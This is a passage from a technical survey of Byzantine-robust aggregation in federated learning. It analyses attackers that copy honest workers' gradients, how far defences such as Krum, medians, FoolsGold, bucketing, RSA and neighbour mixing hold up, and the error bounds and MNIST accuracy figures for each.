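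The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage comes from copying, because neither table includes a run without attackers on balanced data split by digit. Krum and the median might have done badly on that split anyway, since in the unit-vector example they fail to represent all digits even without copies. Copying is the more likely cause for the geometric median, because without copies its aggregate in the example equals the honest average.

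A separate test supports the idea that Krum favors gradients that resemble one another. In the test, 20 workers held data split by digit, and a few Byzantine workers trained on wrong labels. Karimireddy and colleagues recorded which worker Krum chose in each round, and it was almost always a Byzantine one. The Byzantine workers had access to the whole training set, so their gradients were probably more alike than the honest workers' gradients.

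### When averaging has the better guarantee

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, provide a theory of when a plain average can beat robust rules. They study workers that follow the procedure but train on wrong labels. Such a worker can send only a gradient that some set of labels would produce, so the damage has a limit. Two distances determine the result:

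A = the greatest distance of a poisoned worker's full gradient from the honest average

ξ = the greatest distance of an honest worker's full gradient from the honest average

After many rounds, the remaining bound on the squared length of the honest gradient is of order

δ²A² for the mean, and ρ²ξ² for a robust rule

The constant ρ measures how closely a rule approximates the honest average in the worst case. Peng and colleagues show that no rule can achieve a ρ below the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. The mean therefore has the better bound whenever A is at most ξ.

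Duplication always meets that condition, because each attacker sends an honest worker's message. Its distance from the honest average therefore can't exceed the greatest honest distance, so A ≤ ξ. With δ = 0.2, the mean's bound is at most 0.04ξ², compared with at least 0.11ξ² for a robust rule. Under Gaussian noise, A has no limit, so the mean loses its guarantee.

The proofs concern poisoned labels, so applying the theory to duplication is an inference. The proofs assume that each poisoned worker draws its own samples, whereas copying also repeats the copied worker's sampling noise. This difference should affect the noise terms more than the comparison between A and ξ. The bounds also predict the ranking of individual rules poorly. Centred clipping has an error of order δξ², or 0.2ξ² at δ = 0.2, which is worse than the trimmed mean's 0.11ξ², yet it came within about a point of the mean in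 the copying test.

Peng and colleagues ran experiments with ten workers, one of which had wrong labels, and found that the mean's advantage depends on how different the workers' data are. When each worker held one class, the mean was the most accurate rule for softmax regression on MNIST and for a convolutional network on CIFAR10, where the trimmed mean failed. The measured values of ξ and A were close in this case, as the theory requires. With i.i.d. data, the mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules in softmax regression.

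### Honest gradients that cluster away from their average

Real non-i.i.d. data are less symmetrical than eight perpendicular digits, and robust rules can lose useful honest gradients for reasons unrelated to copying. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested several rules on CIFAR10 with 20% of the workers Byzantine. The median and two other rules that use relatively few gradients kept false gradients out on both i.i.d. and non-i.i.d. data. Their accuracy still fell on non-i.i.d. data because they also excluded many honest gradients, so keeping attackers out is not enough to keep the aggregate near the honest average. MultiKrum and the geometric median, which try to use all the honest gradients, let in more false ones when the data were non-i.i.d.

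Honest gradients alone can bias a rule that looks for agreement, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) later found in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*. They plotted gradients from training without attackers on three image datasets. Many honest gradients formed a dense group some way from the overall average, a pattern they call gradient skew. A rule that favours dense groups will shift its result towards this one and give too little weight to the more scattered gradients. Attackers can worsen the bias by placing their messages inside the group. Duplication has a similar effect, but it can create a dense group around a worker that previously had few neighbours.

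The plots are only suggestive evidence, because they use a non-linear method to reduce gradients with a very large number of coordinates to two dimensions, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the average may not appear at the centre of the plotted points. An attack built on the pattern provides more convincing evidence, because it lowered accuracy more than copying did in every combination of rule and dataset they tested.

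In those tests, copying did much less harm to some robust rules than it had on MNIST split by digit. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, MultiKrum reached 83.15% under copying and the geometric median 83.87%, about as good as under any other attack. Each writer's data contain many characters, so copying one writer distorts the mix of classes far less than copying a worker that holds a single digit. The comparison did not include a plain average, so it does not show whether averaging would have done better.

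Centred clipping reached only 11.35% accuracy under copying on ImageNet-12, a set of photographs in twelve classes, where guessing would give about 8%. It also did badly under the five other established attacks in the comparison, scoring between 14% and 21% while most other rules stayed above 50%, so copying is unlikely to be the main cause of its low accuracy. An unsuitable clipping radius is a more plausible cause, since centred clipping is the only one of the seven rules whose result depends on a fixed length that the server has to choose in advance.

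## Whether a server can tell a copy from an honest worker

Duplication would do no harm if the server could discard the copies, but Karimireddy and colleagues argue that it cannot. Every copy is a valid message because an honest worker sent the same vector, so a test that examines one message at a time must accept both or reject both. They conclude that no filter can remove the attackers.

The conclusion follows only if the server has no other information. But the server receives all n messages together, and B + 1 of them are identical. Whether this repetition is evidence of an attack depends on whether honest workers could have produced it.

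### Two explanations for the same messages

Suppose that workers compute gradients on all their data, so there is no sampling noise, and that the server receives the message mₖ from B + 1 workers. There are two possible explanations. In the "honest world", all n workers are honest and B + 1 of them hold the same data. In the "copying world", only worker k holds those data and B attackers copy it. The server sees the same messages in both worlds, so any rule returns the same aggregate. The correct averages differ, however:

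honest world: ḡ + δ(mₖ − ḡ)

copying world: ḡ

Here ḡ is the average of the R messages that remain when the B extra ones are left out. The two correct averages are δ‖mₖ − ḡ‖ apart, and no aggregate can be closer than half that distance to both. In at least one world, therefore,

error ≥ (δ/2) ‖mₖ − ḡ‖

In the unit-vector example with eight digits, δ is 0.2 and the copied message is about 0.94 from the honest average. The correct averages in the two worlds are 0.187 apart, so every rule has an error of at least 0.094 in at least one of them. The plain mean has no error in the honest world and an error of 0.187 in the copying world, so its worst error is twice that lower bound. The geometric median has an error of 0.31 in the copying world, more than three times the bound.

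### A lower bound for any training method

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a similar result for the trained model. For any training method, they construct error functions with between-worker variation of at most ζ² for which the final model x satisfies

E‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ constant × δζ²

E[f(x) − f(x*)] ≥ constant × δζ²/μ

where x* is the best model for the honest workers and μ is the curvature. More rounds or larger batches do not help.

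The proof needs only one parameter. A fraction δ of the workers have the error function (μ/2)x² − (ζ/√δ)x, and the rest have (μ/2)x². If all the workers are honest, the average error is lowest at x = ζ√δ/μ. If the workers with the extra term are attackers, it is lowest at x = 0. The method receives the same information either way, so its answer is at least ζ√δ/(2μ) from one of the two optima. The gradient grows by μ for each unit of distance, which gives

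‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ δζ²/4

f(x) − f(x*) ≥ (μ/2) × (ζ√δ/(2μ))² = δζ²/(8μ)

The paper's appendix gives the second constant as 1/4, apparently because it omits the factor of one half in the error function. The slip does not change how the bound depends on δ, ζ and μ.

Strictly speaking, the attackers in this proof do not copy anyone, because no honest worker has the function they imitate. The proof is easy to adapt so that they do, by giving the extra term to one honest worker as well. With 30 workers and six attackers, seven of 30 honest workers then have the term in the honest world, and one of 24 has it in the copying world. If the term is as large as ζ allows, the squared gradient is at least 0.051ζ² in one of the worlds, compared with 0.05ζ² in the original proof. Attackers that only copy an honest worker therefore give a bound of about the same size.

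A server that knew exactly how many attackers were present could rule out a world without any. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, close this gap by comparing two scenarios that both contain B attackers. They also let the variation between workers grow with the average gradient:

(1/R) Σ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ² + b²‖∇f(x)‖², summing over honest workers

The error f(x) − f(x*) is then at least

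(1/(8μ)) × δζ² / (1 − (2 + b²)δ)

and no method has any guarantee once δ reaches 1/(2 + b²). At δ = 0.2 and b² = 0, this bound is 1.7 times δζ²/(8μ). At b² = 2 it is five times as large, and at b² = 3 a fifth of the workers are enough to rule out any guarantee.

### When the bound does not apply

The lower bound disappears if ζ can be set to zero, leaving only the part of the variation that shrinks with the average gradient:

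(1/R) Σ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ b²‖∇f(x)‖²

At the optimum the average gradient is zero, so every honest worker's gradient must be zero too. One model then fits everyone's data, which is possible when the model is large enough (overparameterised). The same model is best in both the honest world and the copying world, so the server does not have to tell them apart.

The differences between workers must also be mild. Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence to the optimum if

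b² < 1/(60cδ)

The constant c describes the aggregation rule, whose expected squared error must be at most cδ times the average squared distance between two honest messages. With δ = 0.2 and c = 1, b² must be below 1/12. In the unit-vector example, the honest messages have a spread of 0.875 around an average whose squared length is 0.125, so b² would have to be at least 7, or 84 times the limit. Karimireddy and colleagues say the limit is not a serious restriction in practice because one can choose a smaller b² and a larger ζ², but that choice brings back the permanent error of order δζ².

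In their experiments, widening the layers of a small network lowered the measured b² and made the training error fall faster despite Byzantine workers. This suggests that large models reduce the problem, but not that data split by digit meet the condition for exact convergence.

### Identical vectors as evidence

The honest world requires B + 1 honest workers to send exactly the same vector. This is plausible if they hold the same data and use all of it in every round, but it almost never happens with random batches. Two workers with different images of sevens would have to compute gradients that agree in all 7,840 coordinates, which is likely only in special cases, such as when both gradients are zero.

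A server can therefore look for identical messages and keep one from each group. In the standard example with 30 workers, it would drop six messages and average the remaining 24, which gives the honest average exactly. It doesn't need to know which of the seven identical messages was the original. The same check would have exposed the copies in Karimireddy and colleagues' experiment, where each worker drew random batches of 32 images. Their claim that copies cannot be filtered out is too strong for exact copies.

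Attackers can avoid exact matches by adding noise. *Blockchain Assisted Decentralized Federated Learning (BLADE-FL)* (2021) models "lazy" clients that copy another client's model to save work and add Gaussian noise to hide it. Let h again be the standard deviation of an honest gradient in one coordinate. If six of 30 workers add independent noise with standard deviation h to their copies, two copies are about as far apart as two honest messages based on the same data. The noise raises the variance of the plain mean by only 6h²/900, or about 0.007h², on top of the 0.08h² that copying already produces. The bias stays the same because the noise has mean zero.

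The noise must also resemble real gradient noise. In softmax regression on MNIST, the weights for border pixels that are black in every image have a gradient of exactly zero, so noise in those coordinates would reveal a copy. An attacker could avoid this by adding no noise to them.

Attackers that hold worker k's data can do better by drawing their own batches and computing real gradients. Their messages then have the same distribution as those of honest workers with the same data, so no analysis of the messages can distinguish the two worlds. Karimireddy and colleagues' claim is correct for this version of the attack.

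To hide the copies, the attackers in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* copy an honest outlier that has many other honest messages around it, so that any outlier test flags more extreme honest workers instead. This does not hide the copies from a check for duplicates, because all the attackers still send the same vector.

### FoolsGold

FoolsGold, a defence by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, penalises workers for being similar, even if their messages are not identical. Its intended targets are sybils, multiple false identities under the control of one attacker. The method assumes that sybils pursuing a common goal resemble one another more than honest workers do. In each round, the server

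1. adds up all the messages that each worker has sent so far, giving a history Hᵢ;
2. computes the cosine similarity cᵢⱼ of every two histories, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular;
3. finds each worker's highest similarity to any other worker, vᵢ, and multiplies cᵢⱼ by vᵢ/vⱼ wherever vⱼ is larger than vᵢ;
4. sets αᵢ = 1 − (the highest remaining cᵢⱼ) and divides every αᵢ by the largest one;
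5. gives worker i the weight κ(ln(αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ)) + 0.5), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The third step, called pardoning, protects an honest worker that resembles a sybil less than the sybils resemble one another. The constant κ controls how sharply the last step separates workers. At κ = 1, the value used in the tests, a worker gets zero weight if αᵢ is below 0.38 and full weight if it is above 0.62. The server does not need to know the number of attackers.

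Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold mainly against sybils that trained on wrong labels, such as images of 1 labelled as 7. In one MNIST experiment, ten honest clients each held a different digit. Under plain averaging, the attack succeeded much more often once the sybils outnumbered the one client holding the targeted digit. MultiKrum did especially badly because it removed honest clients, whose messages varied more than the sybils' did. FoolsGold withstood nine sybils and, in another test, 990 sybils against ten honest clients. It performed worst against a single attacker, because there were no other sybils with similar messages.

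These results do not show that FoolsGold would stop the sample-duplicating attack. Fung and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see individual honest messages, so their sybils resemble one another but do not copy an honest worker. If sybils did copy one, the honest worker and its copies would all be equally similar. FoolsGold would reduce all their weights to zero, and pardoning would not help because their highest similarities are equal. If that worker were the only one with sevens, the model would stop learning from sevens. One attacker would be enough to exclude an honest worker, and six could exclude six by each copying a different one. This follows from the algorithm, but the published tests do not include such an attack.

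#### Copies that differ

Adding independent noise in each round does little to hide a copy from a server that compares workers' messages summed over many rounds. Suppose the noise is five times as long as the copied message. In one round, the copy's cosine similarity to the original is about 0.2. If the copied message keeps roughly the same direction for 1,000 rounds, its sum grows a thousandfold while the summed noise grows only about 32-fold, and the similarity between the two workers' sums rises to about 0.99.

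Coordinated changes hide copies more effectively. Fung and colleagues had pairs of sybils add opposite vectors to their messages, sending a₁ + u and a₂ − u. The vectors make the messages less similar but cancel when the server adds them up. This attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all parameters, but failed when it compared less than 10% of them, chosen for their influence on the model's predictions. When it compared only about 1%, accuracy began to suffer because honest clients also looked alike.

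Sybils can also monitor how similar their messages are and send harmful ones only when the similarity is low. With two sybils on MNIST, FoolsGold detected the attack if they allowed a similarity above 0.27. Sybils with a lower threshold could evade detection, but they attacked less often and more of them were needed to have the same influence. Fung and colleagues conclude that enough sybils with a suitable threshold can defeat the defence.

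#### Honest workers that look alike

The main tests gave each class to only one honest client, which makes honest histories easy to tell apart. But in the standard example with 30 workers, three hold each digit. Suppose the histories of workers with ones have a similarity of 0.99, and those of workers with the most varied digit have a similarity of 0.97. Their α values are 0.01 and 0.03, which become 0.33 and 1 after scaling. Since 0.33 is below the cutoff of 0.38, the workers with ones lose all influence even if nobody is attacking.

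Fung and colleagues tested clients with varying overlap in their data, from one class per client to the same mixture for every client. The attack changed the labels of at most about 1% of the targeted images. This result measures how well FoolsGold stopped the sybils, but not how evenly it weighted honest workers. In a test on network-intrusion data with a single attacker, FoolsGold wrongly identified an honest client as colluding with the attacker and reduced the model's accuracy.

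FoolsGold and a check for duplicates also require the server to see individual messages, so neither works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that protects privacy by revealing only the sum of the messages.

### Checks that use more than the messages

Some later systems try to stop workers from getting a message in time to copy it. In *PoFEL* (2023), every participant first publishes a hash, a short code computed from its model and a random number. Participants reveal their models only after everyone has published a hash, so nobody can switch to another participant's model in the same round. An attacker could still copy a model revealed in the previous round.

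*When Federated Learning Meets Blockchain* (2020) traces copies by adding a pseudo-random sequence to a model's parameters. A strong correlation with that sequence identifies a copy. Small changes do not hide a copy, because independent noise largely averages out of the correlation over 25,400 marked values. Detection was close to 100% when the parameters had about twice the power of the sequence, but a mark that strong also adds considerable noise to honest models. In tests where six clients, 30% of the total, submitted copies, copying reduced performance by 22.1% on FashionMNIST and 19.6% on CIFAR10. Marking recovered 18% and 13.8%, respectively.

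A server that assigns the data can check whether a worker used its assigned portion. In *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022), the server gives each portion to several workers and compares their gradients. Two workers count as consistent only if they agree on every portion they share. A worker that substitutes a gradient from a different portion would disagree with the honest workers that processed the assigned one.

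Gauntlet, a system by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, applies a similar idea to training that anyone on the internet can join for payment. It assigns each participant its own data in every round. A validator then measures how much the participant's update reduces the model's error on those data and on random data, and keeps a running score:

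new score = γ × old score + (1 − γ) × sign(gain on assigned data − gain on random data)

An honest participant's update usually helps more on its assigned data than on random data, so its score becomes positive. A copier's score stays near zero because the copied update came from someone else's data and helps no more on the copier's assigned data than on random data. The participant whose update was copied keeps its good score, unlike under FoolsGold. Lidin and colleagues used the system to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, combining the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants in each round. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of check in *Covenant-72B* for a model with 72 billion parameters.

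These projects show that the check is practical at large scale, but they use it mainly to avoid paying for copied work. Participants train on similar mixtures of text, so copying causes much less class bias than it does when data are split by digit. The check also requires the validator to have the training data. In federated learning the data stay private, so the server cannot assign data to workers or test an update on the data a worker claims to have used.

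## Defences against duplication and what each costs

Most defences keep all the messages and change how the server combines them, because a server can't reliably pick out copies. These defences have to make robust rules less likely to favour messages that resemble many others, without letting large Gaussian noise through.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues average the messages in small random groups before applying a robust rule. In each round the server

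1. shuffles the n messages;
2. cuts the list into groups of s, with a smaller last group if n is not a multiple of s;
3. averages the messages in each group;
4. applies the robust rule to these averages.

In the earlier example, ten honest workers send +1, ten send −1 and one attacker copies a +1. The median of the 21 messages is +1, although the honest average is zero. Bucketing with s = 2 gives ten pairs and one single message. About half of the pairs contain one message of each kind and average to zero, so the median of the 11 averages is zero in more than 99.9% of rounds.

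Averaging messages in groups of s makes the inputs to the robust rule more alike. If the expected squared distance between two honest messages is at most ρ², the expected squared distance between the averages of two honest groups is at most ρ²/s. But one Byzantine message contaminates its whole group, so if a share δ of the messages is Byzantine, the share of contaminated groups can be as high as sδ. In the standard example with 30 workers, six of them Byzantine, pairing gives 15 groups, of which up to six (40%) are contaminated. Groups of three would leave up to six of ten contaminated, which is more than any robust rule can guarantee to handle.

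Karimireddy and colleagues therefore set

s = δ_max / δ, rounded down

where δ_max is the largest contaminated share that the rule can tolerate. It is just under one half for the median and the geometric median, and just under one quarter for Krum. The expected squared error is then at most of order δρ² for Krum and the geometric median, the best possible order. The bound for the median has an extra factor of d. If only 1% of workers are Byzantine, the geometric median can use groups of up to 49, which brings it close to a plain average. The server needs an upper limit on δ to choose s safely.

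The next table compares test accuracy with and without bucketing in pairs for the two earlier MNIST experiments on data split by digit. One experiment involved copying, and the other had rare digits but no attackers.

| Rule | Copying | Copying, with pairs | Rare digits | Rare digits, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.73% | 92.67% | 98.75% | 98.74% |
| Centred clipping | 91.53% | 92.56% | 98.78% | 98.75% |
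| Geometric median | 78.93% | 91.17% | 82.60% | 97.34% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64.27% | 78.60% | 80.36% | 95.59% |
| Krum | 37.33% | 53.15% | 89.90% | 93.27% |

Bucketing almost closed the gap between the geometric median and the mean under copying, and it reduced the standard deviation between runs from 9.3 points to 0.5. Krum and the median gained about 15 points each but stayed far behind. No rule with bucketing beat the plain mean under copying, but bucketing lets a server use a robust rule against other attacks and lose less under this one.

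Krum's result is not covered by its guarantee. With δ = 0.2 and δ_max below one quarter, the formula gives s = 1, meaning no bucketing. With buckets of two, five attackers can contaminate 5 of the 13 buckets, or 38%, which is above δ_max.

#### A case that bucketing does not repair

In the unit-vector example, the server receives nine messages for the digit 7 and three for each of the other seven digits. The table below shows each rule's weights after the server averages the 30 messages in pairs. The honest average gives every digit a weight of 0.125.

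| Rule | Sevens, without pairs | Sevens, with pairs | Each other digit, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Geometric median | 0.41 | about 0.33 | about 0.10 |
| Krum | 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 on average |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 | 0.50 in 64% of rounds, otherwise 0 | 0 |

The geometric median moves most of the way back to the mean. Krum almost always returns a pair of a seven and another digit, because pairs that contain a seven lie closer to one another than to the rest. The second digit changes from round to round, so the model can learn all eight, but sevens still get half the weight.

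Pairing makes the coordinate-wise median worse. Without it, the median is zero in every coordinate and the model stands still. With 15 pairs, the median is the eighth-largest value, so a digit counts only if it appears in at least eight pairs. Sevens do so if their nine messages fall into nine different pairs, or into eight with one pair containing two sevens:

P(nine pairs) = C(15, 9) · 2⁹ / C(30, 9) = 0.179

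P(eight pairs) = 15 · C(14, 7) · 2⁷ / C(30, 9) = 0.461

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. So in 64% of rounds, the server receives half the gradient for sevens and nothing for any other digit. The other digits can never get through because each has only three messages.

Another digit could pass only if groups had at least five members. Groups of five would make six groups, and a digit would count whenever its three messages fell into three different groups, which happens in 62% of rounds. But six attackers could contaminate all six, so the median would no longer protect against Gaussian noise.

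The median's gain of 14 points in the experiment shows that real gradients are less extreme than this example. This is probably because the gradients for different digits overlap, so many coordinates are non-zero for most workers. Averaging in pairs then makes the values in a coordinate less lopsided and brings their median closer to their mean.

#### The price under Gaussian noise

Bucketing also makes strong Gaussian noise somewhat more harmful. Suppose six attackers send such noise, the other 24 workers have i.i.d. data, and h² is the variance of one honest gradient in a coordinate. In 54% of rounds, the six noisy messages fall into six different pairs and spoil the honest message in each. The geometric median then relies on nine clean pairs instead of 24 clean messages, and the same balance of pulls as before shows that the variance of its error rises from about 0.052h² to 0.096h². This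 error is still tiny compared with the damage the noise does to a plain mean.

### Resampling and SAGA

Resampling is an earlier version of bucketing that keeps the number of vectors at n. The server fills n groups of s messages each, drawing at random from the messages it has used fewer than s times. Every message is used exactly s times, so B attackers can contaminate at most sB of the n groups. In a test with the geometric median, Karimireddy and colleagues found that the two versions converged at almost the same rate. They switched to bucketing because it leaves fewer vectors to process. With 30 workers and s = 2, Krum compares 105 pairs of vectors after bucketing and 435 after resampling.

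Peng and colleagues combine resampling with the geometric median and with SAGA, the correction that workers apply to their gradients before sending them. If worker i has J samples and draws sample j, it sends

vᵢ = ∇fᵢⱼ(x) − ∇fᵢⱼ(φᵢⱼ) + (1/J) Σₗ ∇fᵢₗ(φᵢₗ)

Here fᵢⱼ is the error on sample j, and φᵢⱼ holds the parameters at which the worker last computed that sample's gradient. The second and third terms cancel when averaged over the random choice of j, so the average message equals the worker's full gradient. The message's noise depends only on how much each sample's gradient has changed since the worker stored it. As training settles, these changes and the within-worker variation shrink towards zero, whereas an ordinary random gradient stays noisy even at the optimum.

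Like a larger batch, SAGA leaves the differences between workers in place, so the server still needs resampling to reduce them.

#### What the error bounds predict

As before, σ² and ζ² stand for the within-worker and between-worker variation, and C is (2 − 2δ)/(1 − 2δ). Resampling brings in two more quantities:

C_s = (2 − 2sδ)/(1 − 2sδ), r = (n − 1)/(sn − 1)

Peng and colleagues' bounds on the final squared error are then of the following orders:

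| Method | Order of the error bound |
|---|---|
| Geometric median | C²(σ² + ζ²) |
| With resampling | about rC_s²(σ² + ζ²) |
| With SAGA | C²ζ² |
| With both | rC_s²ζ² |

The factor r is close to 1/s and represents the gain from averaging. The larger constant C_s represents the harm from contaminating more groups. For 30 workers and s = 2, r is 0.49, and the coefficients of ζ² are as follows.

| Byzantine workers | δ | Without resampling, C² | With resampling, rC_s² |
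|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 7.1 | 17.7 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 8.3 | 126 |

Resampling improves the guarantee with up to four attackers and worsens it with five or more. At δ = 0.25 the guarantee disappears. Larger groups don't help here. With three attackers, groups of three give a coefficient of 4.0, slightly worse than pairs.

The copying test with six attackers contradicts this prediction. Resampling improved the geometric median's accuracy with and without SAGA, even though it raises the coefficient from 7.1 to 17.7. Groups of three and four also worked, although they have no guarantee at δ = 0.2.

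The bounds allow a contaminated group to take any value, but a group that contains a copy is still an average of honest messages. Contaminating more groups by copying therefore does much less harm than the bounds imply. Larger groups also bring the geometric median closer to the plain mean, which suffers only moderately under copying. The coefficients are more informative about attackers that can choose their messages freely, and a server doesn't know in advance which kind of attacker it will face.

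#### Memory and step size

A SAGA worker stores a gradient for each of its images, which comes to about 16 million numbers for 2,000 images and the 7,840 parameters of softmax regression. Each of these gradients is the product of the image's pixel values and ten gaps between predicted and correct probabilities. The worker already has the pixels, so it can store just the ten gaps for each image. Deep networks don't allow this shortcut, so a worker with 2,000 images and a ResNet-50 model would have to store about 51 billion numbers.

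The convergence proof also assumes a strongly convex error function and a step size of at most

η ≤ μ / (2√10 · J²L²C_s)

where μ is the smallest curvature and L the largest. With 2,000 samples, s = 2, δ = 0.2 and μ = L = 1, the limit is below 10⁻⁸. Peng and colleagues used a step size of 0.5 in softmax regression, so the experiments support the method much more directly than the theorem does.

Momentum takes fewer resources to reduce within-worker variation, because a worker stores only one extra vector. With the usual setting of 0.9, it averages over about ten recent gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum combined with a robust rule leaves a final error of order δζ², without a σ² term, if training runs long enough with suitable settings. Their result also covers non-convex models. They did not use momentum in the copying test above, so the gains in that test come from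 bucketing alone.

### Penalties for disagreeing

RSA takes a different approach, in which a penalty pulls the workers' own models xᵢ and the server's model x₀ together. If all workers were honest, they would jointly minimise

Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + λ Σ ‖xᵢ − x₀‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Li and colleagues also include a regularisation term for the server's model, which these formulas leave out. In each round, a worker and the server make the following updates:

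xᵢ ← xᵢ − η (gᵢ + λ sign(xᵢ − x₀))

x₀ ← x₀ − η λ Σ sign(x₀ − xᵢ)

The sign is +1 or −1 in each coordinate, which is what limits the effect of large Gaussian noise.

Although this resembles a majority vote in each coordinate, it can take account of rare digits that the median ignores, because honest workers keep adjusting their models to the server's. Suppose a worker's data would be fitted better by a higher value in some coordinate. Its gradient pushes its own value up and the penalty pulls it back, so the value fluctuates around the server's. The stronger the gradient, the more often the worker's value is above the server's. Over many rounds, the signs therefore reflect the size of its gradient, as long as the gradient is no larger than λ.

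Li and colleagues' first theorem makes this condition precise. The penalised problem has the same solution as the original one if

λ ≥ λ₀ = the largest absolute coordinate of any honest worker's gradient at the optimum x*

With i.i.d. data, all workers' gradients nearly vanish at x*, so a small λ is enough. When each worker holds only one digit, the gradients cancel only when summed, so λ has to be larger. But a larger λ also gives each attacker more influence, and with B attackers the remaining squared error can be of order λ²B². Li and colleagues used λ = 0.07 in most of their i.i.d. tests with attackers and λ = 0.5 for data split by digit, which makes this term about 50 times as large for the same number of attackers. They recommend a λ slightly below λ₀, which leaves some disagreement between the models but reduces the attackers' influence.

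#### Why copying has little effect on RSA

Copying does far less damage to RSA than the worst case allows. To the server, B attackers that copy worker k's model look the same as B extra honest workers with the same data and random batches, so RSA behaves as if all n workers were honest. With a sufficiently large λ and a shrinking step size, it should converge to the same model as plain averaging under this attack. Duplication therefore biases RSA moderately, as it does the mean, but RSA also limits the influence of Gaussian noise. This argument is an inference from Li and colleagues' theorems, but it agrees with their copying test, in which RSA came close to the accuracy ceiling even with 8 of 20 workers Byzantine.

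RSA adds little computation. In a run of 5,000 rounds, it was only slightly slower than plain averaging, while the geometric median was the slowest method. RSA's main drawbacks are that λ has to be chosen and that information takes time to spread, because a worker can influence the server by at most ηλ per coordinate in each round. The convergence guarantees also require strongly convex error functions, which excludes neural networks.

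#### Networks without a server

DRSA extends the method to workers that exchange models only with their neighbours. Each worker adds a sign for every neighbour to its own gradient:

xᵢ ← xᵢ − η (gᵢ + λ Σ sign(xᵢ − xⱼ)), summing over the neighbours j

Peng, Li and Ling show that the required λ now depends on how well the network connects the honest workers. The threshold is

λ₀ = (√R / σ_min) × the largest absolute coordinate of any honest gradient at x*

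where σ_min is the smallest non-zero singular value of the matrix that records which honest workers share a link. If all 24 honest workers are linked to one another, the factor √R/σ_min is 1. If they form a ring, it is about 19. A larger λ gives each Byzantine neighbour more influence, since the bound on the error grows with λ² and with the squared number of Byzantine neighbours, summed over the honest workers.

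The settings in the DRSA experiments show the same effect, with λ = 0.01 on a fixed network but 0.4 when each link was active in only 0.5% of rounds. Accuracy hardly changed, although the workers' models differed more from one another. When six of the 30 workers copied an honest one, DRSA was almost as accurate as plain averaging, as the argument for RSA would suggest.

DRSA still suffers from noise in the workers' gradients. A constant step size gives fast convergence but leaves an error that grows with this noise, while a shrinking step size removes the error and slows convergence. BRAVO, from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error*, avoids the choice by correcting the gradients. One version uses SAGA. The other, based on a method called loopless SVRG, replaces the table of stored gradients with a single reference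 model y:

vᵢ = ∇fᵢⱼ(x) − ∇fᵢⱼ(y) + ∇fᵢ(y)

In each round, with probability 1/J, the worker replaces y with its current model and computes a full gradient there. This saves memory, but the worker has to compute two sample gradients per round instead of one, and the full gradients add an average of one more per round.

Both versions remove the noise term from the error bound and converge quickly at a constant step size, but they don't remove the error that attackers cause. The paper proves that no method of this type can guarantee an error below the order of λ² times the number of parameters times the sum of the squared numbers of Byzantine neighbours. BRAVO also remains sensitive to λ. In a copying test, λ = 0.02 worked well, while 0.002 and 0.2 gave worse results.

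### Mixing each message with its neighbours

Random groups reduce variation only on average. In an unlucky round, bucketing can put similar messages together and leave the groups almost as different as the original messages. Nearest-neighbour mixing avoids this risk by replacing each message with the average of the n − B messages closest to it, including itself, before the server applies a robust rule.

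In the unit-vector example, each mixed message averages 24 of the 30 originals. At most nine of these are for sevens, so no mixed message gives sevens a weight above 9/24, or 0.375. If the server breaks ties at random, the other digits get about 0.1 each. The mixed messages differ so little that any of the usual rules returns something close to the plain mean. Krum's weight on sevens falls from 1 to at most 0.375, compared with 0.50 after bucketing, and the median now gives the other digits some weight.

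Mixing also works well against strong Gaussian noise. The 24 messages nearest to any honest message, itself included, are the 24 honest ones, so mixing replaces each honest message with the exact honest average. The six noisy messages stay far away, and the robust rule can limit their effect.

The drawbacks are that the server has to know B and compare all pairs of messages in every round. This requires 435 distances for 30 workers and almost half a million for 1,000, each over all d parameters. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* describes this as too slow for large-scale training. It also reports that bucketing and mixing become much less effective as the share of attackers rises.

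Gradient splitting, which Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed in their 2023 paper on heterogeneous data, uses a robust rule only to score the workers. The server randomly divides the coordinates into several blocks and applies the rule to each. It then adds up each worker's distances from these results and averages the n − B complete gradients with the smallest totals. Shorter blocks make it harder for an attacker to hide a large error in a few coordinates among thousands of others.

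If the server splits the eight coordinates of the unit-vector example into two blocks of four and uses Krum, Krum returns zero in both blocks, so all 30 messages get the same score. If the server breaks the tie at random, it averages 24 random messages, and sevens have an average weight of 0.30, as under the mean. Once the model has learned sevens, nine messages are close to zero and get the best scores, and the server drops six messages for digits the model still has to learn. The other 15 messages for these digits give each digit an average weight of 0.09, compared with 0.10 under the mean, so training continues.

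#### Defences that rely on typical messages

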